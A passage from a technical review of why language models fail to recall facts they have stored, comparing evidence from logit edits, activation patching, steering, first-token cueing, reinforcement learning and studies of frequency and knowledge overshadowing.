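| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 5.0% | 91.5% |

The random edit recovered less than 1% of failures in every model, so a disturbance of this size doesn't help by itself.

The recovery rate depends heavily on the target. Raising the correct answer to the lower quartile of successes, instead of the median, recovered 32 to 82% of failures in the eight main models. Raising it to the upper quartile recovered 94 to 98%. A figure such as 83% therefore partly reflects how much support the researchers chose to add.

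### Failures that the edit cannot repair

If "San" had started at 12 instead of 10, the edit would have raised it to 13, and "California" at 12 would still have lost. Ruscio and Thompson can predict such cases from the unedited state. With $r$ for the original rival, the edit must fail if

$$\lVert W_U[r]\rVert\Big(\langle h,u_r\rangle + (T_a-\langle h,u_a\rangle)\langle u_a,u_r\rangle\Big) > \lVert W_U[a]\rVert\,T_a$$

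The left side is the rival's logit after the edit, and the right side is the correct answer's. Ruscio and Thompson say that an item has a positive excess when the left side is larger. In the eight main models, 7 to 16% of failures had a positive excess, and the edit repaired none of them. It repaired all but at most four of the other failures in each model, and in those exceptions a third token had the highest logit or tied for it.

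The criterion's accuracy isn't evidence for a theory of recall, because the criterion only calculates the edit's result in advance. The criterion is still useful for sorting individual questions. In Qwen3-0.6B, the original rival would stay ahead on 50.7% of failures, compared with 14.3% in Qwen3-14B. The smaller model may have stronger rivals, or the target based on its successes may be lower. It answered only 11.4% of questions correctly, so it might typically have succeeded by a narrow margin.

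When raising the correct answer's score wasn't enough to put it first, the top-scoring token was nearly always the original rival. A third token overtook both in at most 3.3% of failures in the eight main models. This is expected, because the edit barely changes other tokens' scores unless their vectors are close to the correct answer's.

### Why a repair does not identify the cause

The two edits aren't equally powerful. Raising the correct answer moves it past every rival at once, while lowering one rival leaves the others in place. The first two columns of the table therefore don't establish that models usually fail because the correct answer has too little support, rather than because a rival has too much. A fair comparison would lower every rival equally, but that is equivalent to raising the correct answer.

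The rival edit was also mild, because it moved the rival only to a typical level. In the eight main models, it could even raise a rival that was already below that level. Ruscio and Thompson allowed only reductions in the Qwen3 runs, but recovery was still at most 5.9%. Either the weakened rival often stayed ahead of the correct answer, or another wrong answer took its place. Removing the rival completely and recording which answer then ranks first would distinguish these two explanations.

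Ravulapalli and Chadha report ranks in a different setting. Their prompts contain six pairings of a name with a task, followed by unrelated text and a question about one of the names. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, the correct candidate ranked second on only 43 of 193 errors. Removing the top-ranked candidate would therefore have corrected at most about 22% of these errors. The answers were in the prompt, so the share could be quite different for stored facts.

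A larger problem is that the main edit supplies the answer, so it could work even for a fact that the model never stored. Ruscio and Thompson paired each failure whose answer was readable through the logit lens with an unreadable one that had a similar selection margin. In all eight models, the edit repaired the readable failures less often, by 7 to 16 percentage points. If readable answers only needed to be strengthened at the end, the edit should have repaired those failures more often.

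The edit probably recovered readable answers less often because they usually started closer to the target, so it added less to their scores. If two answers are both 2 behind their rivals and the edit adds 3 to one and 1 to the other, only the first will win. The comparison therefore shows that a high recovery rate is weak evidence about whether the model had the fact. It doesn't show that readable answers are harder to recall.

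A useful control would be to raise the support for a randomly chosen wrong answer of the same type, such as "Texas", to the level of a typical success. If the model then output "Texas" nearly as often, the 83 to 92% would mostly reflect the strength of the edit. The random direction doesn't test this, because it favours no particular answer.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how much an edit's success can depend on being given the correct answer. They edited a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B at several points in its training, pushing the model towards either the correct answer or the answer a classifier read from its internal state. After 8,000 of 143,000 training steps, editing towards the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while editing towards the classifier's answer repaired only 56. At the end of training, the figures were 241 and 174 of 271, and an equally large random edit repaired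 21. Early in training, an edit could therefore repair most errors even though the classifier's reading was a poor guide to the correct answer.

### Removing the pull towards frequent tokens

The baseline preference favoured the chosen rival in most failures, and on average it put the correct answer 1.1 to 2.0 logits behind in the eight main models. If this preference caused most of the errors, removing it should correct many of them.

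Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with token frequency from the final state. This shifted the models' choices towards rarer tokens. Compared with a random edit of the same size, it improved the correct answer's margin by 1.07 logits in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.29 in Mistral-7B. But it recovered only 2 to 5% of failures in the eight main models, against 0.5 to 2% for the random edit. In the Qwen3 models it recovered about 1%, no more than the random edit.

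A preference for frequent tokens therefore seems to contribute to many failures but rarely to cause them alone. Removing it often replaces one wrong answer with a rarer wrong one, which is expected if the correct answer had too little support or the model lacked the fact. The preference that Lv and colleagues found in the last layer of GPT-2 may likewise contribute to failures but rarely cause them alone. Baseline preferences unrelated to frequency could still cause some of the errors that remain, because the edit does not remove those preferences.

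### Copying states between prompt formats

To avoid supplying the answer themselves, Ruscio and Thompson took internal states from runs where the model had answered correctly. They wrote each question in four formats, such as one ending with "Answer:" and another ending with "The answer is", and looked for questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They then copied states from the successful run into the failing one and let the remaining layers run normally.

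These failures have the strongest evidence in the study for being recall failures, because the model gives the correct answer in another format. A search of 500 questions per model found only 18 to 45 pairs of failed and correct answers in each of the eight main models. A wider search might have found more, because the formats differed only slightly and the wording of the question never changed.

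The first test copied the last token's state as it entered the last quarter of the layers, which made the correct token the top prediction in 56 to 89% of failing runs. Copying the state from a successful run on a different question did so in at most 12%, so the copied state must carry something about the fact being asked for, not just a general readiness to answer.

By that point in the network, much of the difference between success and failure has already arisen. This is evidence against one kind of late suppression, in which heads in the last layers lower the correct answer because of something in the failing prompt. Those heads could still read that prompt after the transfer, so they should often lower the answer again. Suppression that depends on the last token's own state is harder to exclude, because the transfer replaces that state.

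Ruscio and Thompson also copied only some of the components' outputs.

| Outputs copied into the failing run | Donor: same question | Donor: different question |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs in the last quarter of the layers | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Attention in the last quarter of the layers | 24–64% | 0–36% |

The late MLPs clearly carry support for the specific fact. They may only be passing it on, since their input in the successful run already favoured the correct answer. Copying the outputs of an equally large group of middle layers recovered 39 to 74%, which in several models was as much as the late MLPs recovered. Components chosen at random from all depths recovered 43 to 80%. The support therefore isn't confined to one place, and the experiment doesn't show where it first appears.

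In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing a failing run's late attention outputs with those from a different question recovered 11 of 31 failures, as many as using outputs from the same question. In five of the eight main models, outputs from a different question recovered between 22 and 36% of failures. This is odd because those outputs should contain nothing about the fact. Perhaps it helped to remove the failing run's own outputs, which could have been suppressing the correct answer or promoting a competing answer. But the new outputs might also have helped in a general way, for instance by favouring names over words like "the". Replacing the failing run's late attention outputs with their average over ordinary text would help to separate these possibilities.

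In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite roles for attention and MLPs. Their models had to report a value given earlier in a long prompt. Copying activations from successful runs showed that late attention layers restored the correct value and late MLPs worked against it. The difference may come from the task, because a value in the prompt has to reach the last token through attention, whereas a stored fact can come partly from the MLPs' weights.

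### From the first token to the whole answer

All of these recovery rates are for the first token. Ruscio and Thompson also had the models write out their answers, with the main edit applied only at the first step. The correct first token appeared in 83 to 93% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30 to 38%. Lowering the rival as well didn't consistently help.

For comparison, when the eight models chose the correct first token without help, they gave a correct answer 76 to 88% of the time. After the edit, at most about 45% of the repaired first tokens led to a correct answer. We would expect this gap if the models had never stored many of these facts, and so could begin the answer but not continue it. However, the questions a model gets right unaided are also likely to be easier, and their answers may be shorter. The edit may also fail to provide support that the later tokens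 need.

Several answers can also share a first token. "San" begins both "San Francisco" and "San Diego", so a model that has produced only "San" may finish with either. The edit thus acts partly as a cue, much like adding the first token to the prompt.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined this ambiguity in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. They added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the correct answer. The total was at least 20% in 16 to 47% of wrong answers, and the share of such answers was highest in the largest models. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a suitable first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

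Yeom and colleagues treat the 20% as probability on the correct answer, but some of it may belong to other answers that begin the same way. A model whose only candidate answer is Adam Levine also gives "Adam" a high probability. The figures therefore overstate how often the correct answer was available.

In the remaining cases, the first token was already wrong, sometimes because the correct answer's probability was split among several possible first tokens. When the answer should have been Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave "Saint" 24.4%, "C" 13.1% and "St" 11.5%, about half in total, but the most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 31.2%. This can happen without any component suppressing the correct answer, and no wrong answer has a higher total probability. The selection margin is negative only because it compares single tokens. This pattern was most common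 in small models and in models without instruction tuning.

### When reading a signal does not give control

Several groups have tried to correct errors without access to the right answer. They train a classifier on a model's internal states, then steer the model by adding a vector to its state as it generates text. The results have mostly been poor, even when the classifier worked well.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention. The model missed 79 of the urgent cases. A classifier separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that it scores a random urgent case above a random harmless one (guessing gives 50%). The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 errors but made the model miss 4 of the 65 urgent cases it had caught.

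The classifier's score may overstate how much the model knows. It was already above 95% at an early layer, where the state still mostly reflects the words of the prompt. A physician also wrote 132 of the urgent cases, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier could do fairly well by recognising the writing style.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) decoded whether four models' answers to medical questions were wrong, with AUROCs of 77 to 86%. They then steered the neurons that best predicted errors. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, steering never did significantly better than the controls, although some combinations had too few errors for a sensitive test.

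In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) chose medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. These errors come closer to recall failures, since the model answered the same questions correctly on other attempts. A classifier distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the larger class. None of the 29 ways of steering reliably improved the answers. Liu argues that this is because the direction for these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for the task. Consistent with this, erasing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions did no harm.

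Such steering might fail for the simpler reason that knowing an answer is wrong isn't enough to identify the right one. Ruscio and Thompson's edit raises one named token, whereas a general "error" direction is the same for every question, so it can't favour "California" on one and "Nevada" on the next. When Ravulapalli and Chadha steered towards the answer their classifier had decoded, accuracy in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B rose from 32.3% to 75.3% over all trials, including those the model had already answered correctly.

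A failed edit can also mean that the method didn't work at all. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), steering towards a different answer changed none of 400 answers, even when applied at the point where the model was about to answer. The paper treats this result as uninterpretable. Liu guarded against this problem by checking that the same code could change how often the model refused requests.

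Steering can also work when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model perform a task, such as putting a verb in the past tense. Some worked more than 90% of the time, even though decoding them with the model's output map gave mostly unrelated words.

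## Cues, sampling and training as tests of recall

Outside researchers can't edit the internal state of the strongest commercial models because they don't have access to it. They can change the prompt or let the model reason before it answers, and then count the correct answers. With open models, they can also change the training. These tests can show that a model had stored a fact it got wrong, but not that a component suppressed the answer, because they measure only the output.

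### How many errors are recall failures?

Calderon and colleagues combined their storage test with a test of recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote four questions about each. Two direct questions follow the order of the Wikipedia text (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two reverse questions invert it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). Thirteen models answered every question eight times. A model counts as recalling a fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions are correct.

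The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% when answering directly. When they could reason first, they still failed on 11 to 12%. The newest models in the study, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, so current rates may differ.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would fail the recall test on 28% of facts, so the 26 to 34% is not the share of questions that the models got wrong.

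Still, the results rule out missing facts as the main explanation in these models. Of the facts that GPT-5.2 missed even with reasoning, more than 70% had passed the storage test. But in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor worked out fell from 85% with one billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Most of the experiments on components and internal states used small models, so missing facts remain a serious alternative explanation in those experiments.

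Recall also depended on how well known a fact was. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. Weak support for rare facts would explain this gap, but so would a baseline preference for better-known rival answers.

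The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, but with multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and fail only at producing the answer. But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk club lists Oasis as an option, so the model can start from Oasis, recall the club and check that it matches the question, which requires only the direct link. On the open question, the model may then fail to produce "Oasis" because the club's name gives that answer too little support, as Chughtai and colleagues' one-way routes would predict.

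### What reasoning recovers

Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but not recalled directly, even though the questions require no chain of inference. It recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. With reasoning, these models' answers became more consistently correct, so Calderon and colleagues reject the explanation that the gain comes mainly from more varied answers, some of which are right by luck.

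Reasoning helped most where recall without it was weakest. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 19 percentage points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It may have turned a reverse question into several direct ones, for example by listing bands from Manchester and recalling where each first played.

If a model recovers the correct answer by reasoning, that is good evidence that the fact wasn't missing, but it's compatible with every other explanation of the failure. The written reasoning may add support for the correct answer or weaken its rival. It may also prime the correct answer, since a model that writes "Oasis" while considering candidates puts the word in its own context.

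### A fact that works in only one form

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, deliberately produced recall failures. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M in two stages on invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". They trained the other on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms, including a question and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new facts from the same statements.

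Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts tested. Neither had seen the list item "- Capital of X:" in either stage. When given that prompt, the copy trained only on statements was right 0% of the time, and the other copy was right 97.7% of the time.

Weaker storage can't easily explain this difference. The two copies didn't differ detectably on the statement form, either in the correct answer's probability or in its margin over the strongest rival. Making the second stage four times as long left the failing copy at 0%. The right capital rarely ranked first even among the 2,000 candidate capitals, so that copy wasn't just continuing the list item with some other type of word.

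The first stage helped even when its facts were false. Jang and colleagues gave one model a first stage that matched every country with another country's capital. The model later averaged 68.1% accuracy on two unfamiliar forms, compared with 1.2% after training on statements alone. A first stage about currencies raised the average to 94.4%. The model therefore carried over mainly a way of answering. The last few words of the request mattered most. In a version with five types of fact, ending the list item with "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only model's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%.

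Neither a missing fact nor an equal preference for the same rival answer in every form would explain these failures. The list form might give the capital too little support, or something about it might suppress the capital. Such extreme failures may be uncommon in large models, which have read many kinds of requests. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of each question and found no significant difference between them in any of their 13 models.

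### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recall with First-Token Cueing, in which they wrote the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. Their main results leave out one-token answers, for which the cue would be the whole answer.

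The cue corrected 22 to 49% of errors, depending on the model. It also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but accuracy rose in every model. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, so the benefit depends on which token the model receives.

The cue supplies part of the answer, as Ruscio and Thompson's edit at the first token does, so it could work under any of the explanations, including a missing fact. A model that has not stored which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still produce "Paris" when given the "P".

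Sok and colleagues tested for this with a crossed-cue control. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's own likely starts, defined as the smallest set of tokens holding 95% of the probability, and paired questions with the same type of answer. If one answer is Paris and the other London, both questions get "P" in one run and "L" in another. Each token is the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other, so any peculiarity of the token cancels out. The main comparison included only questions for which the model had originally given the two starts similar probabilities.

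If the cue only supplied information, the model should be equally confident after either start. Sok and colleagues measured confidence by the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. The four models tested were more confident after the correct start on 60 to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This effect is modest. If a model always favours the correct start when it has stored the fact, and is otherwise equally likely to favour either, then it has stored the fact for only 20 to 33% of these questions. The estimate is crude, and partial knowledge could also produce the effect, for example if the model has stored only that the person was French. But the control suggests that some of these errors are recall failures, even though the correct start was far from the model's first choice.

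The models were much worse at finding the correct start by themselves. Sok and colleagues started Llama 3.1 8B's answers with each of 36 letters and digits. On questions where the model's own first character was wrong, the correct character led to a more confident continuation than the median alternative 83% of the time, but it beat the model's own choice only 40% of the time. If the wrong answer had won only because its first token is common, its advantage should mostly disappear once that token is in place. The wrong answer therefore often seems to have support beyond its first token.

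Sok and colleagues also let two Llama models reason about each question 16 times. The 8B model was correct at least once for 77% of its cue-corrected errors, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They treat one success in 16 as a sign that the model has stored the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' storage test excludes reasoning and requires more than half of the answers to be correct. One success in 16 could easily be a guess when a question has few plausible answers.

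### How often the correct answer is the runner-up

Sok and colleagues also recorded the rank of the correct first token when a model answered wrongly without a cue. The figures are averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the correct first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
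| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

In the top row, the model began correctly and went wrong later. The cue changes nothing there, so the 5.5% is a rough estimate of the measurement noise.

The correct first token ranked second to fifth in 21.6% of errors and below 50th in 41%. Removing the model's first choice would therefore usually produce another wrong first token. Ravulapalli and Chadha similarly found the correct candidate in second place in 22% of errors, although their prompts contained the answers.

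A token's rank is only a rough guide to the rank of the answer it begins. The count uses one standard form of each answer, so a model about to write "USA" instead of "United States" might have ranked the right answer higher than the table shows. Several top tokens may also begin the same wrong answer, so a correct token in fourth place could belong to the second-ranked answer.

The ranks make it unlikely that most errors are near ties between the correct answer and another answer. Suppression remains possible, because a strong suppressor could move an answer from first place to 500th. Weak support or a missing fact would also produce a low rank.

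The cue can also correct errors when the correct token ranks low. It corrected about two thirds of errors when the correct token ranked second to fifth, and 30% when the token ranked below 1,000th. In roughly a third of all the errors it corrected, the correct token had ranked below 50th. Some of these corrections are probably guesses based on the cue.

### Training a model to recall

A correct answer with a low rank may still appear if the model answers often enough. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this to improve recall through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. The model answered each training question five times without reasoning. Another language model judged the answers, and each correct one received a reward of 1. Training then increased the likelihood of answers that scored above the average for their group of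 five and reduced the likelihood of those that scored below it. If all five were wrong, the group provided no signal about which answer to prefer.

Yang and colleagues removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, while ordinary training on the correct answers left it at 29.5%. The relative gain averaged about 27% across three models and four question sets. On one of those sets, the much harder SimpleQA, the models started at around 4 or 5% and made no real gain.

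To see which errors the training corrected, they sampled 128 answers to each test question from the original model. Training corrected about 52% of errors when 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, about 84% when at least 65 were, and 6 to 13% when none were.

Yang and colleagues call these last facts "deeply suppressed", but they mean only that the answers had a low probability, and they didn't look for a component that lowers it. A correct answer that never appeared in 128 samples could still have had a nonzero probability. If its probability were 0.5%, it would be missing from all 128 samples 53% of the time. In training, with five attempts in each of eight passes, such an answer would have an 18% chance of appearing at least once even if its probability never rose. This helps explain why questions with no correct sample were useful for training, where they gave 83% of the full improvement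 when used alone.

The gains also shrink with more sampling. After training, one or two samples did as well as 16 or 32 had before, but with 256 samples the original model did almost as well as the trained one. For many questions, training mainly raised the probability of an answer the model could already produce. This suggests that the model wasn't missing the fact, although some successes in 256 attempts will be guesses.

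Training can't have taught the model the test facts, because they weren't in the training set. It must have changed something that many questions share. It could have strengthened fact extraction in general, or weakened a baseline preference or a component that suppresses many answers. It could also have taught the model to give answers in the form the judge accepts.

Yang and colleagues checked the judge by having people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a gain of 14. The human graders accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The samples are too small for a precise estimate, but they suggest that part of the measured improvement, possibly a substantial part, came from answers becoming easier to grade.

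### Frequency and model size

Some answers may be hard to recall because the model rarely saw the fact in training. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to very narrow subjects. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models from four families, they fitted the curve

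$$\text{quality}=\sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\big)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, and $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic occurs in the training text. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the curve predicts a quality of 0.81 on climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and 0.35 on a topic with 32 works.

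The curve explains about 60% of the variance ($R^2=0.599$). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. The correct references from larger models were also to less-cited papers, with a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A model stores more facts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions that represent different facts overlap. With $N$ effective dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt N$. Retrieving one fact therefore brings in interference from many others. Frequent facts have a stronger signal and larger models have less interference, so a rare fact in a small model is the most likely to be lost. On this account, recall fails because the correct answer has too little support, and no component needs to specifically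 suppress it.

The data don't distinguish this account from its rivals, because a baseline preference for common answers or missing facts would also make rare topics harder. The study doesn't separate storage from recall, and the models chose which references to give, so there was no single correct answer to compare with a runner-up. It is also correlational, since Smith and colleagues couldn't vary how often a topic appeared in training.

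Some of the invented references seem to reflect a baseline preference for certain names. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across its 236 references, and "Smith" appeared on all 24 topics. This shows what a model produces when it has little other information available, but doesn't explain why so little was available.

### When a common association displaces a rare one

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* studies competition between facts whose wording partly overlaps. When asked to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen chat model answered "Yoshua Bengio", who fits "machine learning" but not "African". The words that the question shares with other facts seem to have determined the answer.

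The paper's experiments make this precise. Let $X$ be the shared words, and let $a$ and $b$ be details that distinguish two sets of facts. In training, a model sees $X$ with $a$ followed by the answer $Y_a$ in $m$ examples, and $X$ with $b$ followed by $Y_b$ in $n$ examples, where $m$ is larger. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads $X$ with $b$ but answers $Y_a$. The paper measures it as

$$R=\frac{p(Y_a\mid X,b)}{p(Y_a\mid X,a)}$$

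In models trained from scratch, $R$ rose linearly with the logarithm of $m/n$, for ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. It also rose when the shared words took up more of the sentence. The training data contained no false statements, so this kind of error doesn't require misinformation. Because the researchers set the ratio themselves, the rise in $R$ with $m/n$ is better evidence that frequency causes errors than the correlation in scholarly references.

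A high $R$ doesn't show that anything suppressed $Y_b$. It also doesn't show that the model had stored the rare fact, since the model may never have learned that $b$ changes the answer.

A method for correcting these errors gives some evidence on storage. It hides the distinguishing detail, calls the shortened question $X'$, and ranks most candidates by

$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

Suppose "Bengio" has a probability of 40% on the full question and 60% with "African" hidden, while a correct name has 20% and 5%. Subtracting the second log probability from the first gives "Bengio" a score of −0.41 and the correct name 1.39, so the correct name ranks higher. The subtraction removes each answer's baseline preference, measured on nearly the same question without the detail.

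On one of the paper's two overshadowing tests, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 20.8% to 46.8%. In the corrected cases, the model's output already contained information that favoured the right answer, so a missing fact is unlikely. The gain is much larger than the 2 to 5% of failures that Ruscio and Thompson recovered by removing the bias towards frequent tokens. This may be because the test consists of questions prone to overshadowing. Another possible reason is that the other words in the question can favour a wrong answer even if its token is uncommon in general. More than half of the answers remained wrong, and the model may never have stored some of those facts.

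The effect of model size is less clear. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* found more overshadowing in larger models, and *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) also lists model size, after the frequency ratio, as a factor that worsens it. Smith and colleagues found better recall in larger models. Both findings can be true, because a larger model may store many more facts and still favour the more common of two similar ones. The overshadowing experiments also trained every model on the same small dataset, whereas larger models usually get more training text.

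Researchers could test whether overshadowing causes ordinary recall failures by checking the wrong answers that models give about rare facts they have stored. If it does, many of those answers should be correct for a more common question with similar wording.
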